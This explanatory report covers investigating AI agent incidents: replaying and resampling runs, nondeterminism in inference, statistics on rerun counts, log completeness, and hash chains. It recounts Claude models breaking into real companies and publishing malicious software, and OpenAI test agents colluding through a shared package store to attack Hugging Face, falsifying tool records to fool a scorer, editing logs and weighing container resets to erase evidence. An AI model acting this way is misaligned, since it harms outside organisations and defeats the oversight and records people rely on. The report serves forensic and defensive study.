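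If an exact rerun produces the recorded text, the saved inputs and settings are probably correct. But an exact rerun repeats the same random draws, so it doesn't show how often the model would behave that way. Resampling, which means running the model many times with new random draws, can measure that.

Live tools make a rerun more realistic but riskier. The hotel agent would change a real booking again, and the price might be different by now. An investigator can avoid both problems by supplying the recorded tool outputs, as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If it requests Saturday's price, which it didn't do in the original run, there is no recorded answer. The investigator then has to stop the run or have another program make up a plausible reply.

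Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes *NovaFabric*, an open-source recorder for AI agents with several replay modes, called forensic, mocked, semantic and exact. In a mocked replay, the software supplies recorded tool results and stops with an error if the replay diverges from the original run. He warns that because providers change their models, running an agent again later "is a new experiment, not a reproduction". Nobody can rerun a model that its developer no longer makes available, a problem that arose after the Hugging Face incident.

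### Why identical settings can give different text

A model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software uses the temperature, T, to turn these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Here ℓᵢ is the score of word i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the hotel agent can write only "check", with a score of 2, or "change", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "check" is 73%. It rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the word with the highest score.

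With no chance left in the draw, the same input should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because the scores themselves can vary slightly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of an addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,004 again, so the total is 1,000.
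- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. The AI company Thinking Machines took eight numbers that sum to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different answers.

In 2025 Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor (GPU), gave results identical to the last digit. Many engineers had blamed differences between runs on the varying order in which a GPU's many small units finish their parts of a calculation, but the paper showed that this was not the main cause.

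The main cause is that servers handle several users' requests at once, in a batch whose size depends on how busy they are. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. For a single request, the software may split the work between two processing units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each unit is already fully used without splitting the sum, so it computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The text a customer receives can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which an ordinary transcript doesn't record.

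Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

The company then rewrote the main calculations so that they always added numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvements.

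Differences between runs usually begin where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, and then spread because each new token depends on those before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server that batched them. In most of the cases they plotted, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, the texts diverged almost immediately.

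*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs, like changing the batch size, can produce significantly different answers, especially from models that reason at length.

### Making runs repeatable

The obvious remedy, a fixed order of addition for every request, slows the server. Zhao and colleagues found that it could cut a server's text output by up to 74%. In an example from Gond and colleagues, a server handled 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching the server to its deterministic mode for that one request cut total output from 931 tokens a second to 415.

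Their alternative generates text normally, then recalculates it in fixed-size blocks before the user sees it. If a word differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. A company can also apply the check only to selected requests, such as those it might have to audit. Zhao and colleagues instead process each user's input separately, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries. This made servers 15% to 324% faster than the fixed-order approach. Their guarantee doesn't cover different hardware, software versions or number formats, so an investigator would still need to know which ones the original run used.

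"Deterministic" settings in widely used software may not be fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if two runs with the same model, setup, prompt and random state produce exactly the same scores at every position both runs reach. They tested vLLM and SGLang in their deterministic modes. With one small model, three of the four configurations passed every test, but with another, all four failed some tests in every category.

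One of those categories is particularly relevant to replay. A model writes its answer one word at a time, but an investigator can run the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster. In one SGLang configuration, the two methods produced identical scores at only 3 of 384 positions. A mismatch in the scores may not change the chosen word, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug. In their own system, the scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and they proved that its design keeps the scores identical under certain assumptions about the underlying software.

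None of this helps much if the operator used an ordinary server for the original run. An investigator can switch on a deterministic mode afterwards and get the same text every time, but that text may differ from what the original run produced, just as the 80 answers about Feynman differed from one another.

### Checking the recorded words

An investigator who cannot regenerate the text exactly can check whether the claimed model would plausibly have produced it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this one word at a time, checking each word given the recorded words before it, so an early difference doesn't affect the later checks.

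Their method relies on a common way of making the random draw. The software uses the seed to generate a random number gᵢ for each word, adds T · gᵢ to the word's score, and picks the word with the highest total. The verifier repeats the calculation with the same seed and measures how far the recorded word t* falls short of the word it would have picked, t̂:

δ = (ℓ(t̂) + T · g(t̂)) − (ℓ(t*) + T · g(t*))

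Suppose the temperature is 1 and the totals are 1.75 for "change", 1.70 for "check" and −2.80 for "cancel". The verifier would pick "change". If the transcript has "change", δ is zero. If it has "check", δ is 0.05, which a small difference in rounding could explain. If it has "cancel", δ is 4.55, which is far too large for rounding to explain, so the word probably came from a different model, input or setting, or somebody typed it in later.

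In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider had used the stated model and settings. With about 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a cheaper version that stored its numbers less precisely. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. When the provider and verifier used different GPUs, the method could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one model. A single token rarely provides enough evidence, so checking one disputed sentence will often be inconclusive.

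If nobody saved the seed, a verifier can still calculate how likely the recorded words were overall. This can take five to ten times as much text as a check with the seed, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature. A provider can also save short numerical summaries of the model's activations during the run. These can reveal a substituted model within a few tokens, but they don't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could compute them for any text. Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest guarantee but are still impractical. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model.

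These checks can establish which model wrote the words in a transcript. To investigate why an agent acted as it did, researchers have to change something and run the agent again.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

The most detailed public example concerns intrusions by Anthropic's own models. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. By the end of the month it had reached two of the affected organisations. Neither had noticed anything, and they found out only because of the transcripts.

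All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access to the real internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four separate runs, it found the real company's website, broke in and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of customer data. It recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

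Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in a document for the fictional company's employees to install software that did not exist. It published malicious software under that name on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python packages. Opening an account there required an email address, and the model spent hundreds of steps trying to get one, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company and leaked a password, which the model used to get into that company's database.

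The third model was an internal research version. Its practice computer shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a real company's systems. It eventually identified the company as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had taken their instructions to be accurate, and that the most recent of the three had stopped when it found they were not. The company said this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more testing to be sure.

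That explanation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

### The wider search

The July search had also missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. One contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times and also broke into somebody else's machine.

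Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but four is a small sample. A search that missed a quarter of such incidents would still find all four almost a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), if it was equally likely to miss each one.

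### What the reruns showed

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, in which it tested its July explanation that the models had attacked because they thought their targets were simulated. If that were true, stronger signs that the targets were real should have made the models stop. Researchers took the recorded transcripts, edited what the model had just seen, and ran it many times from that point. For runs longer than one step, another copy of Claude simulated the websites and tools. Another language model judged what happened in each run.

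| Where the rerun started | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to decide to publish the package | None | About 45% acted outside the exercise |
| | Signs that the systems were real | Still about 45% |
| | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | None published by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5, near its harmful actions | Reminder of the permitted targets, just before the model's turn | 90% stopped |
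| | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Research model, as it recognised a real company | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
| | Fictional company name instead of the real one | None stopped |
| | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real | All stopped |
| Opus 4.7, around its attack | None | 69% interacted with the real company's systems |
| | Record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
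| | Notice forbidding access | 23% |
| | Instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence against the July explanation. When there were signs that the systems were real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. If the model had acted only because it believed it was in a simulation, it should have hesitated more as its doubts grew.

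The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in only about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

The research model's decision to stop was one reason Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic in July, but the model made the same decision in only 5.5% of reruns. If the original run had gone the more usual way at that point, the attack would have continued for at least some time. The model might still have stopped later, since it would have had more chances, but Anthropic could not tell whether those chances were independent or whether a model that carried on once would keep doing so.

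Opus 4.7 mostly knew that its target was real, so proof of that made no difference, but permission did matter. When researchers stopped the transcript and asked whether it had permission to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company, it always acknowledged that it had none. Its answers changed so easily with the wording of the question that they are weak evidence of what it thought during the attack.

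Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as the misconfiguration. The faults are *biased reasoning*, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and *recklessness*. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

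The same reasoning can mislead software that monitors models. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly said that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

The new explanation fits the evidence better than the old one, but it isn't complete. Telling Mythos 5 plainly that a host was real stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, so its beliefs about the simulation had some influence. The reruns also began partway through the task, and the reminder tests suggest that a model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue, which makes it harder to separate the effect of its beliefs from the effect of its earlier actions. Despite July's experience, Anthropic still says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more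 than resampling, because researchers have more practice interpreting them.

### How much a count of reruns can establish

Investigators also want to know how accurately a set of reruns measures a rate. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each of several models through it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, or 123 of them. If a behaviour appears in k of n runs, so that p̂ = k/n, one standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval is Wilson's formula, with z = 1.96:

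[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With k = 123 and n = 150, this gives a range from 75% to 87%. If researchers repeated the 150 runs many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate. For Claude Opus 5, which took such an action in 31% of runs, the range is roughly 24% to 39%. The two ranges are so far apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

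The interval covers only random variation between runs. It assumes that the runs are independent, but reruns from one point in a transcript share everything before that point. It also doesn't measure how closely the simulation resembles real life. In Anthropic's simulation, an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Whenever Mythos 5 did serious harm there, it had first said that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. This was true in the rerun, because Anthropic could hardly have repeated the original test on the real internet. The rerun therefore couldn't reproduce the mistake it was meant to study, which was believing that real things were fake.

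Even a high rate doesn't explain the original act. Reruns show what a model tends to do when given a particular input, but it may do the same thing for different reasons. In some runs the model may publish a malicious package because it is convinced that nothing is real, and in others because it doesn't much care. Counting the published packages doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

Changing one thing at a time helps narrow down the cause. Fast typing could trigger the Therac-25's fault and slow typing did not, which left little doubt about the cause. Results for language models are usually less clear. The notice forbidding access reduced Opus 4.7's rate from 69% to 23%, so it would probably have stopped the model in any one run. But we cannot tell from these rates what would have happened in the original run, as with the memories that Hagar planted.

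A behaviour may fail to recur by chance. If an investigator had rerun the research model 20 times to see whether it would stop again, at a rate of 5.5% there was a 32% chance that it would not stop even once (0.945²⁰). It would take 53 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it stop at least once. The same applies to a harmful action. If it never occurs in n reruns, the upper end of Wilson's interval is z²/(n + z²), so the true rate could still be as high as 16% after 20 reruns and nearly 4% after 100. At that last rate, an agent that handles thousands of bookings a day would still make many mistakes.

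More reruns won't help if something important is missing from all of them. The hotel agent might have moved the booking because of a saved note about an earlier customer. If the harness didn't log that note, the agent could run 1,000 times without repeating the mistake. A model may also behave better because something in the rerun suggests that it is being tested. An investigator who gets only clean results should therefore compare the rerun's input with the original input, and check the model's reasoning or activations for signs that it recognized the rerun as a test, before concluding that the agent was not at fault.

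## How can investigators tell whether a record is complete and unaltered?

An incomplete record can spoil a rerun, and a false one can send an innocent person to prison. The British Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, because its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. Many said they had taken nothing, but courts trusted the accounts. Around 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

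In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had created false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Investigators therefore have to consider whether an entry was false when the software wrote it or was altered later, and also look for missing entries.

The Post Office Horizon Inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It concluded that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty, although they had maintained that it was accurate. The inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who were held responsible for small sums and others who went to prison. A year later, the inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that he still needed some months to finish the other five volumes,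 which cover Horizon's history.

### The presumption that a computer was working

The figures were hard to challenge because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that a recorded shortfall therefore counted as real unless the defendant could show that the computer was at fault. A sub-postmaster could hardly do that, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the best evidence of bugs.

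Even a computer that nearly always works can be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose that in one year, out of 10,000 branches, staff steal money at 50 and a bug creates a false shortfall at another 50. The accounts are correct for 99.5% of the branches, but half of the shortfalls are false. Only branches with shortfalls end up in court, so the system's general reliability is little help in deciding whether a particular defendant is a thief.

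Until the present rule took effect in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer's records to show that it had been working properly and that nobody had used it improperly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Commission ignored expert advice and misunderstood some of its sources.

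In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the government asked for views on changing the presumption. In February 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment requiring prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment, arguing in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes made the change more important. The presumption was still in place on 10 March, when Lord Beamish, one of the amendment's sponsors, called it an "absurdity" in a debate that Parallel Parliament reproduces.

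Returning to the old burden of proof would help, but that alone might not have been enough to protect the sub-postmasters. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was accurate and would presumably have told the courts so. A defendant also needs the system's error reports and a record of who has changed its data.

### The Hugging Face incident

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had far more data than the sub-postmasters' lawyers had. They also knew that the AI agents under investigation had tried to falsify some of it.

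OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI gave tasks to tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the other agents and the internet. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the way the task required. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that gave them access to some of its internal systems between 11 and 13 July.

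At first, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had used AI to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

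Comparing the two companies' records revealed the link. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. That match alone could have been a coincidence, because some Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the public internet, where a different attacker could also have found them. But in its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store, and an unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave both traces.

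In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI under an agreement that limited the questions they could investigate and let the company redact confidential details.

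Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning.

### Estimating how much was missing

The investigators could not count missing transcripts directly, but the message board was a separate record of what the agents had done. The investigators could pick messages at random and search the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. The share of messages they could trace would indicate how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered.

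This check exposed a serious gap in the transcripts OpenAI had first supplied. OpenAI's staff had chosen these, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six, so some of the apparent gaps were search failures rather than missing records. OpenAI then checked about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%.

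OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, including some the investigators already had. It had selected them with a simple search for any agent in the test that had used the message board. This larger set changed the investigators' understanding of some events. For example, they had assumed that "PHASEONE", which often appeared in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

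The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages. An AI agent searched the transcripts and, for 93 of the messages, found the exact action that had written each one. For six more it found the agent that was probably responsible but not the action, and for one it found nothing. (A more detailed breakdown in their report adds up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.) They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

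Those conclusions are reasonable, but a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. Wilson's formula, which also applies to counts of reruns, gives these 95% ranges:

| What the search found | Messages | Range for the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the message | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| The exact action that wrote it | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

The ranges assume that the search matched messages to agents correctly, and they apply only to the message board. The sample could not include agents that read the board without posting, or messages that agents sent by other routes. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package store. The investigators also found signs that agents had exchanged files on outside services, but think the other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

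Tracing messages from the board to the transcripts also can't reveal messages deleted from the board. Agents could have deleted some, because they had gained administrator access to the server that held the board, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. The investigators searched the transcripts for attempts to delete or edit messages, found some but none that succeeded, and judged it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems.

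Looking for messages that are in the transcripts but not on the board could in principle reveal deletions. The investigators built a database of important messages from the transcripts, and it contained about 110,000 that seemed distinct, far more than the board did. But they attribute most of the excess to messages that agents had tried and failed to post, and some to duplicates. To use the excess as evidence of deletion, they would have had to separate failed posts from successful ones.

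### Gaps and missing times

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some appeared to end too early. In one case, an automatic program that an agent had started was still posting messages about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped.

Other gaps came from container resets. A container is the isolated environment where an agent's programs run. When OpenAI's system reset one, it returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript. The agent also lost its memory of that period, but anything it had posted stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending. If an investigator had asked whether it sent them, the agent could have honestly answered no, and its transcript would have supported that wrong answer.

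The investigators estimated from the timing and typical length of the resets that the resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents discovered the board. This is consistent with the result of the message tracing, and the two methods are different enough that their agreement gives the estimate some support. A direct calculation gave 7.5%, but the investigators thought this was too high, for reasons that OpenAI redacted.

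The transcripts had another defect. They included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators could not tell directly which of two agents had done something first. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example in a dated reply from a website. Between two such moments they assumed that every step took equally long:

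t(k) = t₁ + (k / n) · (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps completed since t₁. If an agent saw that it was 14:00, and 50 steps later saw that it was 14:10, the formula would give 14:04 as the end of the 20th step. But if one of the first 20 steps was a program that ran for eight minutes, and the other 49 shared the remaining two minutes equally, the 20th step ended at about 14:08:47, almost five minutes later than the estimate.

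To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together, so the hidden ones usually had near neighbours.

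OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times were right to within a few seconds. The investigators' times for the other ten were estimates, and all were right to within a few minutes, though ten is too few to rule out occasional large errors.

The reconstructed times are accurate enough to establish that agents discovered the message board on 8 July and turned to Hugging Face in large numbers on 11 July. They are much less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. In one transcript, an agent seemed to have falsified a record before the message board existed. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the agent had not falsified anything.

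### False records inside genuine transcripts

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, the agents had falsified tool records to show a command or result that differed from what had happened. They wanted to fool an automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts to check how they had completed their tasks.

All the false records the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In some cases, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the false result had appeared as planned. The model's writing therefore exposed errors in the tool records, although investigators normally use tool records to check what a model writes. This worked because the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, perhaps not expecting the scorer to read it.

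The 7% figure is probably too low. An AI model made the count, and it missed false records in the transcript of the agent that started the message board. Subtle falsifications would also be harder to find. The investigators' best argument against large-scale falsification is that the agents developed their methods in stages and announced their progress on the board. Going from crude tests to undetectable forgery would probably have left some intermediate cases, and the investigators found none. However, they could not rule out large-scale falsification, and they did not search the board thoroughly for claims of success.

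Some agents also wanted to remove things already in their transcripts, and a few considered triggering a container reset to do it. The investigators saw no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July. But a reset erases recent activity, so a successful attempt might also have erased the evidence that it happened.

### AI readers and an unavailable model

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

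The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

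The third mistake is the most worrying because it could be part of a pattern. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. It would have been useful to have a different company's model read at least a sample of the transcripts too.

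The other 95% or so were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, so the investigators could not question it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This was done for sound security reasons, but it meant nobody could edit a transcript and resample what the model did next. When Anthropic did that with its own models' intrusions, it had to abandon much of its first explanation. Nobody has tested the explanation of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in this way.

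### Which conclusions hold up

There is very strong evidence that a large group of agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face. The message board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own records all support this conclusion, and a gap of a few per cent could not overturn it. The records also agree that the attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders and the transcripts show the agents losing access. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on an AI model's judgement of what counted as taking part.

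Some agents also knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" and continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. One clear example establishes that this happened, whatever the missing transcripts contain, but it is harder to measure how common such knowledge was.

Findings that something never happened are weaker than findings that it did. The investigators found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person to what was going on, and none that had tried. Suppose their search had a 70% chance of finding each attempt. If ten agents had tried, the search would almost certainly have found at least one, but it would have missed a single attempt 30% of the time. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that agents hardly ever tried to alert anyone more strongly than the conclusion that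 none did.

The agents' motive is the least certain of the main findings. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' belief that Hugging Face might host models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. Both motives appear in the records, and different agents may have had different ones. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits better with the fact that many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible, and so had little reason to look for a genuine solution, but it still depends on what the agents wrote.

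### Recording outside the system's reach

The agents found logs inside their own containers and sometimes edited or deleted them. This did not affect the investigation, because OpenAI had recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism. If investigators had only had the local logs, the agents could have falsified the record of the attack.

Separate storage did not keep the false tool records out, however, because the agents had interfered with the system that ran their commands, and the transcript stored the false information from that system. A recorder therefore needs a source of information that the agent can't control, as well as safe storage. For example, an operator could also record commands from outside the agent's machine and use software to compare that list with the transcript. An agent would then have to falsify both in the same way to avoid detection.

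Operators can make gaps easier to find by numbering log entries, so that a jump from 41 to 45 shows that three are missing. If the recorder also adds an entry every minute while it is running, an investigator can tell whether the agent did nothing for an hour or the recorder was off. Letting the agent add entries but not change or delete them makes it harder for the agent to hide what it did.

Records held by other parties are better still, because the agent would have to break into a second organisation to alter them. Investigators could have compared Horizon's figures with customers' bank records, for instance, to check whether a disputed transaction had taken place. Such comparisons work only for events that were also recorded elsewhere, and nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of the agents' reasoning.

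### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means concatenation. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀.

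Suppose the hotel-booking agent's log has three entries, each a single number: Thursday's price of £95, Friday's price of £110, and the booking number, 742. In a toy hash function simple enough to work out by hand, the hash hᵢ of entry eᵢ is the remainder when 31 · hᵢ₋₁ + 17 · eᵢ is divided by 1,000, with h₀ = 0. For the first entry, 17 × 95 is 1,615, so the hash is 615. For the second, 31 × 615 + 17 × 110 is 20,935, so the hash is 935.

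The agent told its customer that Friday cost no more than Thursday. To hide the mistake, somebody at the travel company changes Friday's price in the log to £95:

| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Changed value | Hash that fits the changed log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's price | 95 | 615 | 95 | 615 |
| Friday's price | 110 | 935 | 95 | 680 |
| Booking number | 742 | 599 | 742 | 694 |

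If the employee changes only the price, an investigator who recalculates the second hash gets 680 instead of the stored 935. If the employee replaces that hash as well, the third no longer matches. The employee can recalculate every hash from the change onwards, which makes the log consistent again. But the last hash will then be 694, and anyone who kept a copy of the original 599 will know that something has changed. The copy has to be somewhere the employee can't reach, such as with the hotel or an auditor. It would also reveal if entries had been cut off the end, which the log alone wouldn't show because the shorter chain is still valid.

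The toy function is easy to cheat, since a Friday price of £1,110 would give the same hash as £110. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results and is designed to make finding two texts with the same hash practically impossible.

Now suppose nobody tampered with the log, but a fault in the harness recorded Friday's price as £95 when the hotel's site had returned £110. The hashes would be 615, 680 and 694 from the start, so every calculation would be correct and the last hash would match the auditor's copy. This would prove that nobody had changed the entry since the harness wrote it, but the entry would still be false. Only something outside the log, such as the hotel's own record of its prices, could reveal the error.

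A hash chain would have preserved Horizon's false shortfalls in the same way. If somebody independent had kept the hashes, it could have exposed a change to an existing entry, but not a false transaction that a bug or a member of staff had added as a new entry. It would not have kept false tool records out of the agents' transcripts either.

Hashes also don't identify who wrote an entry. A digital signature can, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it and anyone with the matching public key can check it. It doesn't show that the entry is true, however. On 13 July, 19 of the agents that attacked Hugging Face published public keys on the message board, and by the end of the day they had signed about 430 messages. The names on the rest of the roughly 70,000 messages and files were unverified, so an investigator had to trace a message to a transcript to confirm who had sent it.

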